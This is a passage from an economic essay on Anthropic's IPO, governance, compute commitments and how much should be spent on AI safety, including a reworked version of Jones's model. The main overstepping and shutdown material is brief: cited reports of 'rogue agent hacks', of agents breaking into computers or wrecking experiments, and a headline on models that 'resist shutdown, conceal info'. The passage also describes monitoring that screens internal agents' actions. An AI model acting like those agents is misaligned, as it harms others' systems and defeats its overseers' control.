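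The largest commitments last many years. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less computing than that. It can leave the contract only if Amazon materially breaches it, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic expects to spend part of what it has committed across all its suppliers by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Some deals are easier to leave, such as Anthropic's lease of computing power from SpaceX, which it can end with 90 days' notice from 2027.

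Anthropic has signed contracts into the 2040s, so it plainly expects to be around then. But the contracts also limit its freedom to wait, because its income is much less secure than its bills. Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, and five of them supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. So about twice a year, Anthropic has to replace the products that pay for its ten-year commitments.

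### Why a patient company may still fear a three-month delay

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Sharma, who sits on an international committee for AI standards, proposes a test for any developer's board. Before the company approves a launch, its finance chief would have to model a 90-day delay, showing which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe customers, and what would happen to cash, profit forecasts and pay.

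Anthropic would easily pass the cash part. Its June reserves and its own share of the listing money total about $237 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five computing deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year, or about $26 billion a quarter, once suppliers have delivered everything. With no revenue, that money would cover more than two years of those bills, though not salaries and other costs as well. Delaying one model would not stop revenue anyway, because customers could keep using the old one.

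The larger cost is the risk of losing customers for good. By the earlier formula, a company that earns a yearly profit π and might be overtaken by a rival is worth π/(r + h), where r is the discount rate and h is the yearly hazard of being overtaken. If r is 7 percent and a three-month delay permanently raises h from 20 to 25 percent, the company's value falls by 16 percent. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at the offer price, the loss is $234 billion, nine times the quarter's computing bill.

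A more patient owner loses more from this delay. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same delay would cost 19 percent of the company's value, or $278 billion, because more of that value comes from profits in distant years, which a rival might take. An owner can therefore be content to wait until 2036 for profits and still resist three months of extra testing today. But a patient owner also loses more if a disaster destroys the company, so patience is not always a reason to hurry.

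Some evidence supports the fear of a permanent loss. The research institute Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Safak, estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A three-month delay would use up most of that lead. The downloadable models also usually cost less. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its success depends largely on its ability to keep developing the most advanced models, and that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors without similar constraints. Mowshowitz reads the filing more strongly, as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve its own successors and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

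Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a developer can recover after falling behind. Mowshowitz thinks customers liked its models less than OpenAI's for a while, and quarterly growth fell from 145 percent to about 45 percent. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, and he expected a strong fourth quarter after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. If a delay raises the hazard to 25 percent for only one year, the loss in the example falls from 16 percent to about 4 percent, or $64 billion. That is still a large loss, but a board could defend it if the tests had a fair chance of preventing something worse.

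Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Theft of the model would have harmed the company as well as the public, so the delay is weak evidence of how long Anthropic would wait if most of the danger fell on others.

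If Anthropic paused training, it could still use some of the computing power it has paid for by serving customers with the idle machines. The company treats its computing as one shared pool and says customers want more than it can supply. A delay in releasing a finished model is harder to offset this way, because customers are waiting for the new model.

### What employees own and when they can sell

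A manager may plan for 2036 while the staff who carry out the plan are thinking about buying a house next spring. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion after the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each if the figure excludes the seven founders, who each held more than $20 billion.

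Vesting and lock-ups limit when employees can turn such wealth into cash. Under vesting, employees earn their shares gradually and lose the unearned part if they leave. For some time after a listing, a lock-up also stops them from selling shares they already own. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent on the first day and, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US regulators require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees.

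If an employee's shares have all vested and she wants to sell as soon as possible, she sells 10 percent at the listing, 35 percent after three months and the rest evenly over the following year. On average, she holds a share for six months after the listing. Someone with several years of vesting left has a longer stake in the company, but also loses more by resigning in protest.

An investor who plans to sell has a financial reason to care about later dangers only if buyers can see them. Buyers see a postponed launch immediately but may never learn about an accident that extra testing prevented.

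The lock-up calendar may also draw attention to particular quarters. Under the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, holders can sell up to 1.7 billion shares just after the annual results for 2026. They can sell up to 3 billion more after the next quarter's results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. Many people inside the company will want the share price high on those dates. The trading plans slightly offset this pressure, because an employee who sees an alarming test result cannot sell the next morning and so shares in the consequences for at least another month or two.

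Vesting hardly matters to the founders. Each has about 640,000 share awards of a kind that usually vests in stages, worth $62 million at the first day's closing price, or about 0.3 percent of a founder's holding. Each also sold around $280 million of shares in the offering. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that they cannot sell most of their remaining shares for 365 days. They have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, which weakens their selfish motive to want a high share price. But they still have a reason to care about the price, because charities receive more when it is high.

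Employees with valuable shares helped decide one dispute over control of an AI company. OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but when it did so in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned five days later. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* lists staff with equity, alongside Microsoft and the venture capitalists, among those who forced his return. The employees may have had reasons other than their shares, such as loyalty to Altman or doubts about the board's explanation.

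### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI before that crisis, and they built a more complicated structure, starting with the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They may therefore turn down profitable business. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason.

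Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, however many Class A shares the company issues. Founder LLC owns that share, and the seven founders decide its vote by majority. Any four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined on these matters.

Anthropic's founders effectively choose only three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority, currently four, though one of those seats needs additional approval. Kingston, a business ethicist who has followed the trust on an online forum, notes that its appointees have made up a majority only since April 2026.

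The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. If it objected to a release, it would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with others who would.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its rules for judging and limiting the risks of its models. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to release the model. Sharma describes one exception, in which both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for release relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already pose. This is one of the more useful rules in the policy because it applies when rivalry is most likely to weaken caution. Sharma asks who makes sure the approvals come before the release.

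| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if the case relies heavily on risks that rivals already pose |
| Who fills four of the seven board seats | The trust, with extra approval for one seat |
| Who fills the other three | In effect the founders, through the Class F share |
| Whether to dissolve the trust | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |
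| Whether to go to court to enforce the trust's terms | The trustees, the company, Founder LLC, or outside investors with 10 percent of the relevant votes |

The 10 percent threshold rules out nearly all investors. An investor or group must hold the shares for at least a year before the case and keep them until it ends. According to Financial Express, each founder's stake of about 237 million shares is 3.2 percent of Class A stock after the offering. If the threshold is measured against Class A shares, a 10 percent stake would cost around $70 billion at the first day's closing price.

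The rule for dissolving the trust has changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a safeguard for investors that required a large majority of stockholders, which would increase over time as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique from AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Under the rule NPR describes, investors can no longer end the trust by themselves, and a single founder can block its dissolution. But if the founders all agree to end it, they need only an ordinary majority of the other voters.

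The Class F share will eventually disappear as founders leave. Once most founders have left, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). An investor who wanted to take over the shareholder-elected seats would then have to win more than one annual election.

### The company's case and its critics

Anthropic argues that investors' demands should not settle questions about a dangerous technology, and that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It tells shareholders that they may lose money as a result. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a warning that the company's decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models,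 "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe".

The structure makes the promise more credible than it would be at an ordinary listed company. If Anthropic postponed a model and its shares fell by a third, no hedge fund could buy up the stock and replace the founders. Power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk kept control after the June listing, because Amodei needs at least three other founders to agree on how to direct the Class F share.

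Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, is less confident about what would happen in a real dispute. He told NPR that if there were a disagreement over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of further tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trust and take away its control. Both groups own a lot of stock, and a founder with $23 billion of shares loses $2.3 billion on paper when the price drops by a tenth. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the new wealth to also change the company's culture.

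Mowshowitz reaches a similar view of the trust after reading the prospectus. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as it matters, since he thinks their special share will probably last until after AI far exceeds human ability. With the employees' support, they can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, neither of whom made his career in AI.

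He criticizes the tone of the filing even more strongly. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Lawyers write a prospectus to prevent lawsuits by disappointed investors, so it is an odd place to look for a company's real intentions. But the same lawyers had every reason to warn shareholders if the company was planning large unilateral sacrifices.

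Jesse Fried, also of Harvard Law School, worries about the opposite danger, that guardians of a company's mission may have too much power. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter found only three companies that had given such guardians the power to override investors. At Ben & Jerry's, independent directors refused in 2021 to renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, the parent company, Unilever, gave the firm permanent rights anyway. OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman, and its safety-minded members lost their seats. Fried prefers the design of the third company, Anthropic, because he expects guardians who know that investors can remove them to push for caution without going too far.

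Tallarita and Fried describe the same power but disagree about whether a trust that nobody could remove would survive a serious conflict. OpenAI's experience favours Fried. However, when he spoke in June, he understood that a large majority of investors could end the trust, whereas the published terms require the founders to agree. The trustees must therefore worry most about offending the seven founders whose decisions they are meant to check, one of whom is the chief executive.

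### OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet

OpenAI gives its overseer more formal power. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its former parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions, and state attorneys general require it to pay attention to safety and security.

In practice, nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. Fried, who says Altman selected the current board, expects little trouble from it soon, but he thinks later directors would be as free to act as the directors were in 2023. The arrangement may not last that long. If investors dislike the structure when OpenAI tries to go public, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

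OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic did. Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicts a listing as early as 2027. While it stays private, OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly results or watch a daily share price, but it still has to impress investors. It was seeking new money in October at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors in a funding round judge a company's growth as closely as stock analysts do. A developer that raises money every year may have a shorter horizon than a listed one with two years of cash.

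Founders have long held most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google, through shares with extra voting power. Both companies also have large advertising businesses, so they can still pay for computers if a model arrives three months late. Anthropic has no other business to support it. Of the big developers, Meta and Alphabet are probably best able to wait, although both were raising more money for data centres in the autumn of 2026, and a late model could also weaken the products that earn their profits.

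Meta's ability to wait has not always made it careful. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. These investors were asking for more caution, and a founder with most of the votes could ignore them. Nobody can say whether the activists' proposals would have prevented the harm.

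### Which arrangements buy time

An arrangement lengthens a developer's horizon if it gives the people in charge more time before they must show results or lose their pay or position. Large cash reserves do this regardless of who controls the company. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic would like to borrow more at some point. Debt would shorten the horizon, because interest is due whether or not a model is ready.

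Founder control also gives more time before being judged, but only to founders, who can use that time as they like. They can ignore greedy shareholders in order to be careful, or worried ones in order to be first. Some of the shareholders who lose influence may have longer horizons than the founders. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30 percent of the shares in the offering by the end of the year. These funds hold a company's shares for as long as it stays in the index. They usually own its competitors too, so they lose less when business moves to a rival and more when an accident damages the whole economy.

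The trust could lengthen Anthropic's horizon more reliably, because its members gain nothing from a high share price. But it can do so only if the founders leave it in place when it disagrees with them, which has not yet been tested. OpenAI's Foundation has wider powers but adds little independent judgment while the same people sit on both boards. Anthropic's staggered board would give directors three-year terms, but only after most of the founders have gone. The lock-ups last for months, or a year for the founders, which is short even compared with the time between model generations.

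None of this changes the share of a catastrophe that the company would bear, which mattered more than the discount rate in most of the earlier examples. Only the public-benefit duty addresses that share directly, because it requires directors to consider people outside the company. It does not set how much weight those people get against shareholders, and they are not among those who can go to court to enforce the trust.

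## How much is spent on AI safety and how much would be justified

If a company has to consider the public's interests but can choose how much weight to give them, its managers decide how much to spend on safety. Judging whether they spend too little requires knowing what they spend now and what more spending would be worth. Data on current spending are patchy, and estimates of the value of spending more range from nothing to trillions of dollars a year.

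### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is one of the more detailed disclosures. It covers one sample week, 13 to 20 July according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* About 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development that week went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

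The two shares are percentages of different totals, so they can't be added together. Neither total includes the computing used to serve customers. Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'* omitted this and reported that 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power went to safety, which overstates the share.

Anthropic has not given a dollar figure for its spending on safety research, and the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September did not disclose this spending either, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The prospectus called the returns on safety research unclear and warned that it competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers.

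Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If all of that had gone to research, and if the July week was typical, safety work would have used at most $537 million of computing, or 3.3 percent of revenue for the period. Research took most of the computing but not all of it, so the true figure is probably between $270 million and $537 million.

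The 6 percent figure excludes salaries and doesn't show how many people work on safety. Their pay is part of the $5.3 billion that Anthropic spent on things other than computing in 2025. Computing made up the other $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

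Some of the largest sacrifices for AI safety never appear in a budget. After two incidents that it reported in late July, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, giving up progress and revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). When a critic challenged Anthropic's record, Amodei listed other sacrifices, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

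Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish the same measurements. The industry has no standard method for producing them, so two companies could report 6 percent and mean different things by it.

### What counts as safety spending

According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic screens every action of the roughly 30,000 AI agents that do research on its main internal platform, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. This screening protects the public from agents that break into people's computers, but it also protects Anthropic from agents that wreck experiments, so a company that didn't care about the public would still pay for some of it.

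Much safety work also serves a commercial purpose. Anthropic told investors it believes that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure systems. If it is right, part of its safety budget is ordinary product development. According to The Business Times, the company also argues that only powerful AI can counter the threats that AI creates. On that view, even training a stronger model might count as safety spending.

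When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so 6 percent is a cautious estimate of all the work that improves safety. It may still overstate what the company spends purely for other people's benefit.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to separate capability work from other work for a different purpose, a legal or voluntary limit on the computing that companies use to improve capabilities. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capability work than let capability work escape the limit. They admit that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, and that no classification can perfectly identify which activities will speed progress.

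*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a requirement that would avoid most of these rulings. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allocation to build a better product would therefore reveal that work to its competitors. This would discourage cheating, though it might also discourage safety research that depends on secrets a company wants to keep.

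Checking the shares is also hard. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, including the hours, user, model and data. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of a company's total computing, the error is at least as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

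### The value of a smaller risk of death

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the most direct attempt to work out how much spending would be worthwhile. Jones had earlier modeled how much danger to accept in return for growth. In the 2025 paper, he assumes that AI will arrive anyway and considers how much to spend on making it safer.

The $10 million or so that US agencies put on a life comes from small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. On the same scale, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth

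1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. US GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's output. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. He estimates that the disease killed about 0.3 percent of the people at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in lost activity while trying to avoid it. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI higher than 0.3 percent. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

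The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire risk, so a programme that removes only a third of the risk is worth a third as much. Jones therefore needs a model of how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

### Jones's model

Jones writes the chance of extinction as δ(x), where x is spending on safety. (This δ has nothing to do with the pure time preference in the Ramsey rule.) He assumes

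δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·exp(−ax)

Without spending, the risk is δ0. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. That part shrinks with spending as risk does in the spending rule, with a in place of k. In the baseline, δ0 is 1 percent and φ is one half, so unlimited spending would lower the risk to 0.5 percent.

A representative person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the remainder, c. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Whoever survives it enjoys the rest of life, which is worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

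u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)]·β·V

where u is the welfare from consumption and β is the discount factor, the weight on welfare after the period ends. Jones sets it at 0.99 for each year, equivalent to a discount rate of about 1 percent.

As in the spending rule, the best amount is where the last dollar's cost equals its benefit, which gives the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

The left side is the welfare that the last dollar would have provided if it had been consumed. The right side is the reduction in risk from that dollar, multiplied by the discounted value of survival. As spending rises, the left side grows because consumption becomes scarcer, and the right side shrinks because each extra dollar reduces risk by less, so the two sides are equal at one level of spending. If the left side is already larger at zero spending, the best amount to spend is zero.

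In the baseline, V covers only the deciding person's own remaining life, which Jones values at $10 million, or 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Ten years of ageing and discounting reduce this to about 122 years of consumption, or $6.8 million.

The last factor is how effectively spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP on safety would eliminate half of the removable risk, and he also considers values from zero to 99 percent.

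With these assumptions, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. In ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions and no weight on future generations, the average was 8.1 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in about 65 percent of the runs. No spending was justified in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was small and the spending ineffective. Giving some weight to future people raised the average to 18.4 percent.

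### A mismatch of units

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of a $56,000 income each year for ten years would cost about $88,000 a person. According to Jones, it would lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $6.8 million a life, that reduction is worth about $23,000, roughly a quarter of the cost.

The March 2025 draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. One unit of spending is therefore ten years of GDP, while one unit of benefit is one year of consumption, so the draft overstates the benefit of safety spending relative to its cost by a factor of ten. When both are measured in years, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline raises the chance of survival by an amount worth only 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

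The model itself is sound. With a ten-year period, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. So the 15.8 percent that Jones reports for a 1 percent risk is correct for a 10 percent risk, and the 8.3 percent he reports for a half-percent risk is correct for a 5 percent risk. The table shows new solutions to his condition, calculated with matching units.

| Assumptions | Share of GDP worth spending each year if the risk is 1% | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 10% |
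|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 0 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Discount rate of 7% instead of 1% | 0 | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| Discount rate of 15% | 0 | 0 | 1.6% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 0 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| The danger comes in 5 years instead of 10 | 0 | 16.9% | 28.3% |
| Future people also count, as one more generation of today's size | 4.9% | 22.3% | 29.5% |

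Jones's claim that spending 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile still holds if the risk exceeds about 2.6 percent and his other baseline assumptions are kept. It no longer holds in most of his simulations, which draw the risk from between 0 and 2 percent. Only about one in six of these simulations would justify any spending at all. If the risk were drawn from between 0 and 10 percent, about half would.

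At a 5 percent risk, raising the discount rate from 1 to 7 percent cuts the justified budget by more than three-quarters. The table changes only the weight on the ten-year wait and keeps the value of a remaining life fixed, because that value comes from what people actually pay for safety. The earlier example with a $10 trillion harm was less sensitive to the rate because safety was assumed to be cheap. In Jones's model safety is expensive, so even the right amount of spending is only just worthwhile, and a modest change in the discount rate can eliminate most of that spending. The country's remaining risk of extinction changes less, from 3.9 percent at Jones's rate to 4.7 percent at 7 percent.

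Giving weight to future people changes the justified budget most when the risk is low. Jones counts one further generation, no bigger than the present one, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Many philosophers would give far more weight than this to everyone who might ever live, but it is enough to raise the justified budget at a 1 percent risk from zero to 4.9 percent of GDP. A government that cares even slightly about people not yet born could therefore justify large budgets to reduce risks that its present citizens, thinking only of themselves, would accept.

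### How well anyone knows the risk

The answer depends heavily on whether the danger is nearer 1 percent or 5 percent, and the evidence cannot settle that. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made this point as the discussant of Jones's paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2023; the slides have the wrong year for a 2025 paper) praised Jones for taking on an important problem with little data, then listed reasons to distrust the survey of researchers. People tend to overstate small probabilities, vivid dangers come to mind easily, and answers shift with the wording. He also quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

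These biases mostly push the estimates up, but Jones had already left a margin by using 1 percent when the survey's median was 5 or 10. With the units corrected, the result depends on that margin. Taking the survey at face value gives a budget of 8 to 16 percent of GDP, while using Jones's 1 percent, a fifth of the lower median, gives a budget of zero.

Lashkari raised the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. An ambiguity-averse planner prepares for the worst probability that seems credible. If credible estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, this planner acts as though the risk were 10 percent and spends 15.8 percent of GDP. The rule is hard to apply consistently, because a country that followed it for every speculative danger would soon need to spend more than its entire GDP.

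He also pointed out that the planner in Jones's model decides once, whereas a real government can learn as it goes. That weakens the case for committing a tenth of the economy for a decade based on today's guesses. Research that would show whether the risk is 1 percent or 5 becomes easier to justify, because the answer could redirect trillions of dollars.

Lashkari considered Covid a loose comparison because its deaths and the cost of avoiding them were both easy to see. He suggested climate change instead, and put the share that the United States spends on mitigating it at 0.6 to 1.2 percent. That figure is evidence of what a rich country has been willing to spend on a slow, contested danger, but not that the amount was right for climate change, let alone for AI.

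### How much risk a dollar removes

The effectiveness of safety spending is even harder to estimate than the risk. The earlier example assumed that $690 million would halve the risk. Jones assumes that it would take a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, to halve only the part of the risk that spending can remove. These figures differ by a factor of 42,000, and neither is based on measurement.

Very large safety budgets make sense only if safety work is useful but expensive. Suppose that the risk is 1 percent, that half of it is removable, and that each $690 million spent halves whatever removable risk remains. By the spending rule, Americans should then spend about $9 billion in total over the decade, which would remove almost all of the removable risk. At Jones's higher price, they should spend nothing. The largest budget at this level of risk, about 2 percent of GDP a year, comes from a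 price between these two.

The lowest cost estimate, that each $690 million spent on safety halves the danger, looks doubtful. Anthropic's spending on safety computing alone could total $9 billion within a decade at the 2026 rate, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, still fears a major disaster within a year.

An experiment from April 2026 gives a little evidence that some safety research is getting cheaper. Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open-ended safety research problem and let them propose ideas, run tests and share results. In 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97 percent of a performance gap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. This was one problem, and Anthropic both chose it and reported the result. Progress on it could also be measured with a score, which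 isn't true of many of the hardest safety questions. The same agents also speed up capability research, which may leave less time for safety research even if it gets cheaper. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of all its AI development to them.

The field also might not be able to grow fast enough to use the money well. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, 23 times Anthropic's total operating expenses in 2025. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, that would pay for 290,000 researchers, compared with Anthropic's entire staff of 5,300. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars spent in a hurry works as well as a billion spent on an experienced field. In practice, a sudden increase in funding would probably first raise the pay of existing researchers and fund weak projects. This problem is worst when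 the danger is close, which is also when the recommended yearly spending in the table is highest.

Safety can require slower AI development as well as research spending. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect AI development itself, so a planner cannot choose safety spending and the speed of development separately. A mandatory pause needs few extra researchers, so the staffing limit does not apply, but it would delay whatever cures and growth AI would have brought.

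### Society's budget and a developer's budget

Under-investment, as defined earlier, depends on whether the next dollar is worth spending, so it can be assessed without knowing the ideal total. At $10 million each, the lives of the roughly 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion before discounting. Another $1 billion for safety is therefore worthwhile to them if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by at least 1 in 3.4 million.

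That threshold is low, and it would be lower still if the calculation included the rest of the world or future people. It is also a far smaller change in risk than anyone could measure. In Jones's baseline, the first billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 8 million, which falls short of the threshold. If the initial risk is 5 percent, the same billion lowers it by about 1 in 1.7 million, which is enough to justify the spending. Society probably does spend too little, since the threshold is so low and many researchers estimate the risk at well above 1 percent, but this is a judgement about probabilities and can't be confirmed by auditing safety budgets.

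A developer that counts only its own money needs a much larger reduction in risk to justify spending on safety. A company worth $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, gains from spending another $1 billion only if the money lowers the chance of its destruction by at least 1 in 1,750. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years roughly doubles the required reduction, to about 1 in 890, while ignoring everyone else's lives multiplies it by nearly 2,000. Spending $1 billion to lower the risk by between 1 in 3.4 million and 1 in 1,750 therefore benefits the country but loses money for the shareholders.

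Jones's percentages do not show how much a single developer should spend for the public's sake. A country that wanted to spend 1 percent of GDP would put the money wherever it removed the most risk. Some work has to happen inside the companies, because only they can examine an unreleased model, but universities and government institutes can do much of the rest. The organisation that does the work does not have to pay for it. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax would charge every developer in proportion to its computing, so none would be at a disadvantage to its rivals.

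A developer's realistic choice is how to divide the computing it already has. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing to one research team. If Anthropic had raised the share it used for safety from 6 percent to 20 percent in the first half of 2026, it would have moved at most $1.25 billion of computing. To be worth that much to Americans, the move would have had to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 2.7 million. Taking this computing from capability research would also have slowed Anthropic's next model. The delay might have been a further benefit to the public or a harm, depending on how dangerous the model was and which diseases it could help cure. It would have cost Anthropic money either way, because the company earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

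## Whether pressure for early returns reduces spending on safety

If Anthropic moved computing power from its next model to safety research, it would lose revenue within months, while the benefit might take years to appear. Managers in older industries make similar choices when they decide whether to replace a valve or train a new worker. The effect of financial pressure is easier to study in those industries because regulators count injuries and deaths.

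### Earnings forecasts and injuries at work

Analysts forecast a listed company's quarterly earnings, and its share price can fall sharply if it misses a forecast. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent per share below the forecast.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether managers compromise worker safety to meet earnings forecasts. They matched 35,350 yearly injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2011 with the earnings of the 868 companies that owned the workplaces. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they report that the injury rate was about 12 percent higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at other companies. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured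 at companies that only just reached the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

Among the companies that only just reached the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. This looks more like the effect of a short investment horizon than of a high discount rate, because a company that discounts heavily would neglect safety every year, however close it was to a forecast. Alternatively, a rush of orders could have both raised profits to the forecast and tired the workers out, although the result held after controlling for many other differences between companies.

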